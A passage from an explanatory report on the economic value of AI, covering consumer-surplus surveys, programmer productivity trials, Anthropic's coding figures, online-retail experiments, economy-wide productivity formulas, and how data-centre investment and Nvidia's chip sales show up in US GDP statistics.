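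A high willingness to accept may not mean that a product makes its user better off. Sunstein describes an experiment in which people who left Facebook for a month became happier and less anxious, yet still wanted a median of $86 to stay away for another month. In another study, college students wanted an average of $59 to stop using TikTok for a month, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their college, themselves included, to stop. They used TikTok partly because others did, and a student who uses AI mainly to keep up with classmates could be in the same position. The Stanford researchers say their study is not a full welfare analysis and leaves out effects on others and harms such as digital addiction.

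### One month without any AI tool

Multiplying a monthly value by 12 assumes that users lose the same amount from each month without AI. The researchers suggest that users might need more than 12 times as much to give up AI for a whole year as for one month, so their total may be too low. The evidence from Facebook is mixed. In one of the auctions that Corrigan and colleagues ran, the average payment students demanded to give up Facebook, after subtracting the nuisance of closing the account, rose from $4.17 for one day to $37.00 for seven days, or $5.29 a day. The median per day did not rise. The average for a week, scaled up to a year, was about $1,900, within the range of $1,139 to $2,076 that other groups asked for a full year.

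The question also covers the loss of every AI tool at once, so the total suits an estimate of what AI as a whole is worth but is a poor guide to the value of any one company. A user who loses only ChatGPT can switch to Gemini or Claude, and Egan and colleagues find that consumers increasingly treat these services as substitutes. Search engines, Wikipedia and colleagues remain available to someone who accepts the offer, so a careful respondent has already allowed for them. The blog post would halve the total to account for these same alternatives.

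The survey's wording leaves some doubt about what respondents thought they were giving up. The paper's main text refers to "all AI tools", but its questionnaire uses "any AI tool", which some respondents may have read as one tool of their choice. Respondents may also have forgotten the AI built into search results and customer service, as the paper notes. Either problem would make the estimate too low.

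### Overlap with gains at work

Almost half of the March respondents used AI for their jobs, and their median value was $9.10 a month higher than that of otherwise similar users. Part of the $172 billion may therefore overlap with the productivity gains that employers measure. An employee who earns a bonus with AI's help will want compensation for losing the tool, but the work behind the bonus also counts as output. There is no such overlap when AI lets the employee finish early, because output figures don't include the extra free time.

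The survey does not separate the value of AI at work from its value outside work. In late 2025, according to Bick and colleagues, 56% of working-age adults used AI for some purpose and 49.7% used it outside work, so about 6%, or one user in nine, used it only at work. If these users value AI as much as the average user, excluding them would lower the $172 billion total by about $19 billion. People who use AI both at work and outside it are a larger source of uncertainty, because their single answer covers both uses. Adding the whole $172 billion to an estimate of productivity gains would count some benefits twice.

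### The comparison with company revenue

The 2024 estimate became well known partly because it was much larger than AI companies' sales. Collis and Brynjolfsson compared the $97 billion with roughly $7 billion of American revenue from generative AI at OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google, in an extract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). The 2026 paper makes a similar comparison, using the four companies' worldwide consumer revenue in 2025, $14.2 billion, as an upper limit on their American consumer revenue.

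The source does not support that description. The $14.2 billion is a July 2025 forecast of worldwide spending on generative AI models by Gartner (2025), a market research firm. Its press release describes spending by organisations and does not mention the four companies. A year later, Gartner (2026) put the 2025 figure at about $13.0 billion and forecast $28.3 billion for 2026.

Consumer revenue can be roughly re-estimated from the total 2025 revenue of OpenAI ($13.1 billion) and Anthropic (about $4.6 billion). Egan and colleagues cite estimates that consumers provided about 75% of OpenAI's revenue in 2024 and 60% at the start of 2026, and about 20% of Anthropic's. These shares imply that the two companies earned between $9 billion and $11 billion from consumers worldwide in 2025. Google and Microsoft would add to that, but the total would probably remain well below the $116 billion surplus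 estimated for American users alone. The paper's conclusion that surplus exceeds consumer revenue therefore holds despite the faulty figure, provided that the mean is roughly right. With the median, the 2025 surplus would be only $3 billion or $4 billion, and the conclusion would not hold.

Collis calculates that consumers received about 93% of the benefit in 2024, based on $97 billion in benefit to consumers and $7 billion in revenue for companies. The calculation counts all of that revenue as the companies' gain without subtracting their costs, so even a correct revenue figure would not show how users and companies divide the gains.

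## Productivity gains in software work and online retail

Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, which buy its models mainly to save work or to sell more. Surveys that ask individual users how much they would have to be paid to give up AI capture little of what those businesses gain. Experiments on particular kinds of work provide better evidence, and researchers have run large experiments in software and online retail. But a gain on one task must go through several more steps before it makes a whole economy richer, and part of the gain can be lost at each step.

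### From a faster task to a richer economy

Suppose a programmer spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, and an AI tool cuts that to 12. Checking and repairing the AI's code takes 3 hours more than checking the programmer's own, which leaves 5 of the 8 hours saved. The programmer then loses an hour waiting for a colleague to approve the code, goes home an hour early and uses the other 3 hours for more work. Writing code takes 40% less time, but the programmer's output rises by only about 7.5%, a figure that leaves out the benefit of the extra hour at home.

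If programmers account for 20% of the firm's costs, the firm can produce about 1.5% more with the same resources. If they account for 2% of costs across the economy and all make the same gain, the economy can produce about 0.15% more.

Time spent on work that AI doesn't speed up also limits the gain. Even if the tool wrote all the code instantly, the programmer's other 20 hours of work would remain, so output could at most double. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law: speeding up a share *p* of a process can make the whole at most 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic has run into this limit because Claude now produces code faster than the company's engineers can review it.

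### METR's trials of experienced programmers

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the best-known experiment on programmers between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

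That result is now out of date. It describes the tools of early 2025 on projects that suited them badly, since the average project was more than ten years old and had over a million lines of code. One participant warned at the time, in the LessWrong post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, that citing the result three months later would be a mistake. The participant had also kept tasks out of the study when they seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

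This second problem grew much worse in the follow-up trial, which METR (2026) began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

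METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because the trial tended to miss the people and tasks that gain most from AI. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put others off. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks, and one said they avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take them 20. Another completed none of the tasks that METR required them to do without AI. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

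A trial can greatly understate AI's time savings if developers leave out a few tasks. Suppose a developer has nine 2-hour tasks on which AI saves 5% of the time, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to 2 hours. If the developer submits only the nine, the trial will show a saving of 5%. Across all ten, AI saves 18.9 of 38 hours, or about half. METR believes that missing data affects only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), adjusted for the missing tasks and developers using assumptions that deliberately favour large gains, and estimated a speedup of 20%.

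Programmers report much larger gains in surveys. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. At that rate, they would produce the same value in 29–50% less time.

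These answers are probably too high. Respondents put the gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, but METR's first trial, under way that month, found that AI slowed developers down. The two groups did different work, but the developers in the trial were also too optimistic about the effect. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

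The follow-up trial's savings of 4% and 18% are therefore probably too low, and the survey's 29–50% is probably too high. Both sets of figures predate the models programmers were using by autumn 2026.

### Anthropic's coding figures

Anthropic reported in its prospectus that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and that in the third quarter each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. In *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, a report for the news site Infobae, Montoro (2026) points out that Anthropic does not define what counts as a contribution.

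The definition matters because the company had published a much lower figure a few months earlier. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase for the second quarter, measured in lines of code that engineers merged into the company's codebase, and puts Claude's share of merged code in May at over 80%. Either code per engineer rose more than fivefold from one quarter to the next, or the two figures measure different things.

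Neither figure measures the value of the code. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". One reason is that AI tends to write more code for the same job. In METR's first trial, developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, according to Kwa (2026), a METR researcher.

AI also leads people to write code that they otherwise wouldn't have written. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a human would have needed four years to do the same work, but the fixes may be worth less than four years of an engineer's salary. If those four years would have cost $1 million and the errors were costing the company $200,000, nobody would have fixed them without AI, and the fixes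 are worth $200,000. For this reason, Epoch AI, a research group that estimated how long unaided engineers would need to reproduce AI-assisted code, treats its results as an upper bound.

Even useful code is only part of an engineer's or researcher's job. Kwa uses a standard economic formula to estimate how much an eightfold increase in code raises a researcher's total output:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

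Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI, which Kwa takes to be half. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or 2.8. Kwa lowers this to about 2.5 because AI probably helps less with the most important code, and accepts that longer or barely useful code could bring it below 2. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. Progress in AI also depends on computing power, which does not increase when researchers work faster. Kwa gives labour a weight of 0.55, an estimate taken from another researcher, so a 2.8-fold increase in researchers' output speeds up AI development by a factor of only 1.8.

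The 45-fold figure is much less informative. The same formula converts it to a 6.7-fold increase in output, but that result depends heavily on how easily code can replace other kinds of work, which nobody has measured. That uncertainty hardly matters for an eightfold increase, because Kwa's estimate stays between 2.7 and 3 over a wide range of assumptions. For a 45-fold increase, Kwa's equations give anything from 3.7 to 12 over the same range. If much of the extra code is padding or has little use, even 3.7 is too high.

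### Seven experiments at an online retailer

Sales reflect value more closely than lines of code do, and researchers can measure them directly in retail. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, analyse seven experiments at a large cross-border online retail platform. Between September 2023 and June 2024, the platform added generative AI to one part of its business at a time. It randomly assigned customers, or in one case products, to the AI version or the usual one, and kept prices the same. One of the researchers worked for the platform and two consulted for it.

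| Use of AI | What the comparison group had | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | a notice that no help was available | sales up 16.3% |
| Interpreting search queries | basic translation | sales up 2.9% |
| Product descriptions | human-written descriptions or none | sales up 2.1% |
| Marketing messages to phones | human-written messages | sales up 1.6% (could be chance) |
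| Titles of Google adverts | human-written titles | sales down 4.5% (could be chance) |
| Contesting disputed card payments | sellers and outsourced staff | success rate up 15% |
| Translation in live customer service | agents working in English | satisfaction up 5.2% |

The platform's own staff calculated the last two results and did not report whether they could be due to chance.

AI helped most where the platform had previously offered little or nothing. The chatbot raised sales by 16.3% compared with no service at all. Compared with human agents, it raised sales by 3.7%, which could easily be chance. A chatbot that passed difficult questions to human agents raised sales by 11.5% compared with the agents alone, although the evidence for that is fairly weak. AI descriptions raised sales by 6.5% for products whose existing description was missing or very short, and had no clear effect on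 the rest.

Fang and colleagues scale up the effect of each experiment to a full year. Better search added 6.48 cents per customer in nine days, or $2.63 over the 40.6 such periods in a year. The chatbot adds $1.31 to $1.64, product descriptions 54 cents, and marketing messages 15 to 37 cents. The total is between $4.63 and $5.18 per customer per year.

This total is probably too high for the average customer. The chatbot experiment included only people who had asked for help, and the calculation assumes that a typical customer asks once every two months. If only one customer in five did so, the chatbot would add about 30 cents per customer. The search experiment covered people who searched in Arabic, Japanese or Polish, which the platform's older translation handled badly, so customers who search in other languages may gain less. The total also leaves out the adverts, where AI may have reduced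 sales. But it covers only four uses of 2023 and 2024 models, and the platform had more than 60 by 2025.

The $5 also measures extra sales, which can be much larger than the benefit to society. Suppose the goods cost $4 to supply. If the customer would otherwise have bought nothing, the platform and its sellers gain $1, and the customer gains whatever the goods are worth to them beyond the price. If the customer would have bought the same goods from another shop at the same price and cost, that shop loses the $1, and society gains only the customer's saved time and trouble. In both cases, the cost of running the AI must be subtracted, but the researchers had no data on it.

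Nobody knows how the extra sales divide between these two cases. Fang and colleagues found no significant change in what customers bought elsewhere on the platform, but they could not see purchases from other shops or tell whether customers had just bought things sooner. AI made customers more likely to buy but did not increase how much buyers spent, which is consistent with either case.

There is better evidence that customers were not tricked into bad purchases. Return rates fell by 3.9% with AI product descriptions and by 11.4% with AI marketing messages, and they did not rise significantly in any experiment that measured them. Customers with AI-assisted search also looked at slightly fewer products before buying. If competing shops adopt the same tools, they may win back the sales they lost, but shopping will still be easier for customers.

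### The economy-wide formula

For small changes, economists estimate the gain to the whole economy with a simple formula, known as Hulten's theorem:

productivity gain ≈ share of total costs in the affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

This is how a 7.5% gain among programmers who account for 2% of costs became 0.15% for the economy in the earlier example. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu used the formula to estimate that AI would raise US productivity by 0.71% over ten years. He started from research suggesting that AI could affect about 20% of the economy's tasks, measured by cost, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within a decade. That leaves 4.6%, or roughly the 5% of output cited by Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*. Early experiments in writing and customer support suggested an average labour saving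 of 27%, and labour made up about 57% of costs:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.0071, or 0.71%

The 23% now looks like the weakest input. Acemoglu took it from a study of image-recognition AI, a much narrower technology than today's models. According to Anthropic, its best model in March 2024 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and two years later a successor could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours. Firms can probably use AI profitably for a much larger share of their work than seemed likely in early 2024, although ability on software tasks is an imperfect guide to ability in other jobs.

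The evidence on the average saving has changed less. In software, Acemoglu's figure of 27% lies between the savings in METR's follow-up trial and the savings workers report. The table shows how the ten-year gain changes with each input, keeping labour at 57% of costs.

| Share of the economy's costs in affected tasks | Labour saved in those tasks | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
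| 4.6% (Acemoglu) | 27% (Acemoglu) | 0.7% |
| 4.6% | 50% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 27% | 3.1% |
| 20% | 50% | 5.7% |
| 40% | 50% | 11.4% |

If firms used AI for every task it could affect according to Acemoglu's source, the gain would be more than four times his estimate, even with no change in the average saving. Forecasts from large institutions are higher still. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, expects AI to add about 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and the bank Goldman Sachs expects 1.5, as Shenk reports, which come to roughly 5% and 16% over ten years. On this formula alone, Goldman's figure would require firms to halve the labour in tasks that make up more than half of the economy's costs. The formula leaves out new products and the extra investment that higher productivity encourages, so a larger forecast is not necessarily wrong.

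### Korinek's high-growth scenarios

The economist Anton Korinek has published scenarios in which GDP growth reaches 18% a year. Shenk describes this as 25 times Acemoglu's figure, but Acemoglu's figure is a gain spread over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. If GDP grew by 18% every year for a decade, it would end up more than five times as large.

Acemoglu and Korinek disagree mainly about which tasks AI will learn to do. Acemoglu separates easy tasks, which have a clear measure of success, from hard ones such as diagnosing a patient or teaching a class, where success depends on context and is difficult to verify. He expects AI to contribute little to hard tasks, and he expects workers to move into them when their easy tasks disappear. Korinek thinks difficulty varies continuously and that AI will learn harder and harder tasks as developers use more computing power.

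The simple formula holds only for small changes, so Amdahl's law is a better guide to what Korinek's scenarios would require. Even if AI did its share of the work instantly and for free, the same workforce could produce five times as much only if AI did at least 80% of all work. Growth could then continue if machines learned the remaining tasks too, because firms can build machines much faster than a population can grow. AI could also speed up the research that leads to better machines.

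The evidence from software supports Korinek's view of how quickly AI takes on harder work, but it also shows that the slowest remaining step limits the gain, as code review does at Anthropic. AI has barely affected the work in much of the economy. Health care alone is about 18% of US GDP, and much of it involves physical care, which robots still do badly. For the economy to grow 18% a year, AI and robots would have to do most of that work too, and no current evidence shows that they can.

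### The delay before gains reach national statistics

As of May 2026, Shenk judged that the national evidence favoured the sceptics. AI implementation was below 10% in most sectors, according to US Census Bureau data. Wage gaps between occupations should narrow if AI is spreading from easy work to hard work, but they had not, and patents per researcher had not started to rise.

The Census figures are compatible with the finding that 56% of working-age adults were using generative AI by late 2025, because that survey counted anyone who used AI for any purpose. An employee who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email has not changed how the firm operates. Software shows a similar gap between the leaders and everyone else. Claude writes nearly all of Anthropic's code, but Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, accounted for only about 4% of the changes that programmers recorded on the code-hosting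 site GitHub in early 2026, according to METR. The total share of AI-written code is higher because programmers also use other AI tools.

Earlier technologies also took a long time to affect productivity, about 40 years for electricity and 20 for computers, according to Shenk. Firms had to redesign their work around the new machines, which cost money before it brought a return. If a firm with 100 employees takes five of them off their normal work for a year to rebuild its processes around AI, its output and measured productivity fall by about 5% that year, even if the new processes later raise output by 10%. When many firms start such projects at once, the lost output can hide the gains of firms that have finished.

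AI may spread faster because firms can use it over the internet with equipment they already own, and because it can do some of the redesign itself. The retailer in the seven experiments increased its uses of AI from a handful in 2023 to more than 40 in 2024, and its daily requests to AI models rose from 50 million to over a billion between mid-2024 and mid-2025. Hospitals and banks will probably move more slowly, since they also have to satisfy regulators and settle who is liable for the AI's mistakes.

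If output per hour rose faster in industries that use AI heavily than in similar industries that do not, that would be better evidence of productivity gains from AI than faster GDP growth alone. Building data centres raises GDP whether or not anyone saves work by using them.

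## Data-centre investment in the US growth figures, 2025–2026

By the autumn of 2026, companies were spending roughly $840 billion a year on US data centres and the computers and communications equipment that fill them. That is about 2.5% of GDP, as the Harvard economist Jason Furman notes in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). Only the part of this spending that pays for American production adds to GDP, and economists disagree about how large that part is. Their estimates of its contribution to US growth in 2025 range from nearly all to nearly none, mainly because they treat imports and software differently.

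### Why an imported server adds nothing to GDP

Statisticians usually calculate GDP by adding up spending:

GDP = *C* + *I* + *G* + *X* − *M*

Here *C* is consumer spending, *I* is investment, *G* is government spending on goods and services, *X* is exports and *M* is imports. The first three include goods made abroad, so statisticians subtract imports to leave only what the country produced.

| | Investment | Imports | GDP |
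|---|---|---|---|
| A $100 server from abroad | +$100 | −$100 | $0 |
| $100 of building work by American firms with American materials | +$100 | $0 | +$100 |

Furman assumes that about 90% of spending on computers goes to imports, along with 80% of spending on communications equipment and 10% of spending on construction. On those assumptions, a $1 billion data centre with $700 million of computers, $100 million of communications equipment and $200 million of construction would require $730 million of imports, so it would add $270 million to GDP.

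The GDP calculation subtracts imports only to remove foreign production that the investment figure already includes, although news reports often describe imports as a drag on growth. GDP would have been the same if the cloud company had bought no server. It would have been higher only if the company had bought an American server instead, and few exist.

### Share of GDP and contribution to growth

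A category's share of GDP measures how large it is, while its contribution to growth depends on how much it has changed:

contribution to growth ≈ share of GDP in the previous period × growth rate of the category

Data-centre investment adds to GDP growth only when it rises, and it subtracts from growth when it falls. For example, if a category of spending makes up 4% of GDP and grows by 25% in a year, it contributes 1 percentage point to growth. If spending then stays at the new level for another year, it contributes nothing to growth, although it is still almost 5% of GDP.

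A spending category's share of GDP is easy to confuse with its contribution to GDP growth. An article from the Richmond Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, calls AI investment "a larger contributor to overall economic activity than consumer spending" in the first half of 2025. But consumer spending is about two-thirds of GDP, and the technology investment in question was about 4%. The claim is roughly true only of contributions to growth, and only before subtracting imports.

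Shares of growth are also unstable, because they divide one small number by another. In the last quarter of 2025, AI-related investment contributed about 0.75 percentage points to growth before subtracting imports, according to economists at the Federal Reserve Board. The Bureau of Economic Analysis now puts total growth in that quarter at an annual rate of 0.2%, so the contribution was nearly four times total growth. Contributions in percentage points are easier to interpret.

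### Three estimates for 2025

In the best-known estimate, from September 2025, Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US GDP growth in the first half of the year, and that without them the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1% (Lichtenberg, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, 2025).

Goldman Sachs later reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Gizmodo reports that Jan Hatzius, the bank's chief economist, said AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* puts the contribution at 0.4 percentage points for the year.

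Furman's figure does not subtract imports. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), three economists at the Bank of Italy, subtracted them for the same categories in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*. They found that technology investment contributed more than 1 percentage point to growth in the first quarter of 2025, but only about 0.3 points after subtracting technology imports. The net contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. Imports made a large difference in the first quarter partly because purchases of foreign computers and parts rose at an annual rate of 236%, while American companies were stocking up ahead of new tariffs.

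The 92% looks high even before subtracting imports. According to Carpinelli and colleagues, the investment grew at annual rates of 36% and 20% in the two quarters, an average of 28%. Multiplying that by its 4% share of GDP gives 1.1 points, or about 70% of the economy's average growth rate of about 1.6% on the data then available. The research firm Evercore ISI also estimated 70% before subtracting imports. BEA has since raised its growth estimates for the two quarters to 0.1% and 4.0%. Unless technology investment accounts for the whole revision, the rest of the economy grew faster than Furman's calculation implied.

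Software largely explains why the Bank of Italy figures are above zero. In the first three quarters of 2025, it added 2.4, 3.3 and 0.4 points to the growth of private fixed investment, which is roughly 18% of GDP. Software therefore added about 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1 points to GDP growth, close to the total for all technology investment after imports (0.3, 0.6 and 0.2). This implies that computers and other equipment added almost nothing after imports, which is consistent with Goldman's view. But most software is not AI, and the accounts don't report AI software separately. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, attributes all the growth in such categories to AI in one set of estimates, but calls this "probably too aggressive".

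Morningstar accepts that imports must be subtracted but thinks Goldman leaves out the parts of a data centre that aren't computing equipment, such as the building and its power supply. It thinks Goldman also leaves out spending on AI services, which Morningstar says the accounts treat as investment in intangible assets.

The first addition, data-centre construction, is clearly right because American firms do most of the building work, but it is probably small. In *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, Menzie Chinn finds that including this construction through 2025 would not change the overall picture. The second addition, spending on AI services, is less certain. Some of this spending counts as investment, but Carpinelli and colleagues classify a company's ChatGPT subscription for general staff use as an ordinary business cost, which adds nothing to GDP directly.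 If Morningstar treats such subscriptions as investment, its figure of 0.4 points is too high.

| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Imports subtracted? | Contribution to growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | first half of 2025 | information-processing equipment and software | no | 92% of growth, or about 1.5 points |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | first three quarters of 2025 | the same | yes | 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 points |
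| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | AI-related investment | yes | about zero |
| Morningstar | 2025 | AI investment, including buildings, other equipment and AI services | yes | 0.4 points |

Morningstar would raise its estimate to 0.6 points because it believes BEA misses some investment in computing equipment. The other estimates don't include that correction.

Furman also acknowledged that the 0.1% did not describe what would have happened without the boom. Interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, he said, and growth elsewhere might have made up about half of what AI investment added. The same caveat applies to every figure in the table, because each is an accounting contribution and doesn't show how much the economy would have grown without the investment.

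### The Federal Reserve economists' estimate for early 2026

The estimate of 0.75 points before imports comes from *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a July note by economists at the Federal Reserve Board. They add up the contributions of software, data-centre construction, power facilities and computers, then adjust for trade in computers and parts. For the first quarter of 2026, they estimate a contribution of 0.73 percentage points and calculate that net imports of computers and parts subtracted 0.45 points.

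The 0.73 contribution is net of imports. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* explains that it would have been larger without the drag from imported parts, and the previous quarter's figures are consistent with this.

| | Before imports | Net imports | After imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.75 | −0.61 | 0.14 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1.18 | −0.45 | 0.73 |

The 1.18 is the sum of the two published figures, 0.73 and 0.45. The 0.73 is already net of imports, so subtracting the 0.45 from it would count them twice and give only 0.28. When the note appeared, BEA estimated first-quarter growth at 2.1%, so AI-related investment net of imports made up about a third of the total. BEA has since raised its estimate to 2.5%.

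The import adjustment is the weakest step. Some imported computers are household laptops, which count as consumer spending and shouldn't be subtracted from investment. The accounts don't show how many, so Soto and colleagues use a proxy, the share of capital goods in all imports of capital and consumer goods. If the country imports $60 of capital goods for every $40 of consumer goods, they subtract only 60% of the computer imports.

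That proxy could be too low during a server boom. If it is 60% but companies buy 90% of the imported computers as investment, the drag in the first quarter would be 0.68 points instead of 0.45, and the net contribution would fall from 0.73 to 0.50. The adjustment also leaves out imported electrical and cooling equipment, some of which goes into the buildings that Soto and colleagues count.

Other choices have less predictable effects. The estimate includes all software and all power facilities, whether or not they serve AI, but excludes communications equipment, some of which connects servers in data centres. Soto and colleagues acknowledge that economists have no agreed way to identify AI investment in the national accounts. Their 0.73 is a reasonable estimate for a broad group of technology categories but probably too high for AI alone.

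### The third quarter of 2026

In October, BEA estimated that the economy had grown at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised that to 4.3% in November, mainly because investment and consumer spending were higher than first estimated. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the extra business investment to software and the AI buildout.

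In the first estimate, inflation-adjusted investment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% for computers and related equipment and 9.6% for software, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026). Computer prices had fallen for decades before the AI boom, but they rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter, according to *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026). Spending on computers in dollars therefore grew at an annual rate of about 55%. Technology companies report their capital spending without adjusting for inflation, so its growth now overstates the growth in the equipment they obtain.

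Trade subtracted 3.3 percentage points from growth in the first estimate, partly because imports of chips surged. When BEA revised AI-related investment upwards, it revised AI-related imports upwards too. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), Chinn finds that investment in computers and software still raised growth by about as much as imports of computers and semiconductors lowered it. Chinn measures contributions to growth over the quarter alone, when the economy grew by about 1.1%, so these figures are comparable with the annual rates that Soto and colleagues use only after multiplying by about four.

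Chinn's calculation may understate the boom's contribution. It leaves out data centres and power stations, which American builders construct. It also subtracts every imported semiconductor, including those that manufacturers put into cars and those still in warehouses. When a chip is in a warehouse, Chinn subtracts its import from AI's contribution but counts the addition to inventories with the rest of the economy. This could matter in the third quarter, when growing inventories made the largest difference from the quarter before, as James Hamilton explains in *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (Econbrowser, 2026). It isn't clear how many of the goods added to inventories were chips.

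Furman's 2026 estimate compares GDP with what it would have been without the data-centre boom, which avoids the swings in single-quarter figures. Furman entered the increase in data-centre spending since mid-2024 into the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but imports accounted for about 1 point of that. In the model, the extra spending raised GDP by about 0.3%, an average of less than 0.15 percentage points of growth a year.

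This estimate leaves out software, which partly explains why it is lower than the figures of Soto and colleagues. Unlike theirs, it accounts for the rise in interest rates that extra spending causes when the economy is already near full employment. It depends on one model, as Furman says, but it is better evidence of the boom's effect on GDP than the 92% figure.

Furman finds that rising share prices have added about as much to GDP as construction and equipment, because shareholders who feel richer spend more. Including this effect doubles the gain in GDP to 0.6%. Bigot and Espic, writing for the Banque de France, estimate that rising share prices accounted for about half of the 2% growth in US consumption in 2025. Their figure covers all shares, not just those of companies that benefit from AI, and assumes that households spend 2.7 cents of each extra dollar of share wealth. This effect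 would reverse if share prices fell, even if the data centres kept running.

### Nvidia's missing exports

The calculations so far treat the full price of an imported server as foreign production. Part of that price pays for design work at Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) argues that the accounts miss most of the value of this work, and that growth over the past year was therefore about 0.3 percentage points higher than BEA reported.

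Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but has no factories of its own. In Epoch AI's simplified example, Nvidia pays contractors in Asia $10,000 to make a chip, then sells it abroad to a foreign server maker for $40,000. The server maker builds the chip into a server and sells that to an American data-centre owner for $50,000. Of that $50,000, foreign companies added $20,000 of value and Nvidia added $30,000.

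| | What the accounts should show | What they show |
|---|---|---|
| Investment by the data-centre owner | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Exports by Nvidia | +$30,000 | $0 |
| Imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| GDP | +$30,000 | $0 |

The subtraction of $50,000 is correct only if Nvidia's $30,000 has first counted as an export. It never does, for several reasons:

- US customs officers record goods that cross the border, and Nvidia sells the chip without bringing it home.
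- The accounts record exports of intellectual property when a foreign company pays for a design. Here Nvidia pays the manufacturer, and the price of the chip includes the design.
- A separate category covers goods that American traders buy and resell abroad, but only if they resell them in the same condition. Contractors test and package Nvidia's chips in between.

Most American companies that manufacture abroad don't create this gap. When Apple imports an iPhone, the import price covers only what Apple paid the manufacturer, and Apple adds its margin when it sells the phone in the United States. Nvidia's margin is also missing from Taiwan's accounts, and therefore from the world total.

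Epoch AI asked BEA to confirm the analysis. BEA replied that customs documents do not record the transactions needed to count such sales, and that no other source does. This reply supports the mechanism but not the 0.3-point figure. International guidelines call for countries to count these sales as exports, but BEA decided against doing so because of the missing data and objections that the change would make foreign manufacturing look American. Carpinelli and colleagues also warned in January 2026 that the accounts might miss the American profits of companies that produce hardware abroad.

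Epoch AI estimates the gap using the operating profit that Nvidia reports in the United States. This is a sensible proxy because much of the rest of Nvidia's value added is pay for research staff, and the accounts already count research as investment. But some of the profit may come from chips that Nvidia sells after they reach the United States, in which case GDP already includes that profit.

The effect on measured growth depends on how fast the amount missing from GDP rises. Nvidia earned about $120 billion before tax in the United States in the year to January 2026, roughly 0.4% of GDP. If it had earned the same amount the year before, measured GDP would be too low but its growth rate would be about right. The missing amount would have to rise by about $100 billion in a year to reduce measured growth by 0.3 percentage points. Epoch AI calculates that the gap could reach almost 2 points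 by the end of 2028, but that assumes Nvidia's profit keeps growing exponentially.

Another official measure, gross domestic income (GDI), should in theory capture Nvidia's value because it adds up the wages, profits and taxes that production generates, including Nvidia's profits. GDI should therefore have grown faster than GDP. It did in the second and third quarters of 2026, but by only 0.1 percentage points at an annual rate. That is weak evidence either way, because GDI has larger errors of its own, including from income that people hide from the tax authorities.

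Epoch AI explains the mechanism convincingly and gives a plausible estimate of its size. Its argument implies that calculations that subtract the full price of imported servers, including Goldman's, understate what AI adds to American production. However, the 0.3 points include chips that Nvidia sells for data centres in other countries, so they reflect the American chip industry as well as investment in American data centres. The gap is also small compared with some revisions to GDP growth. When Epoch AI published its analysis in August, official growth for the previous quarter was 1.5%, and BEA has since raised it to 2.2%.

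### Software, data and model training

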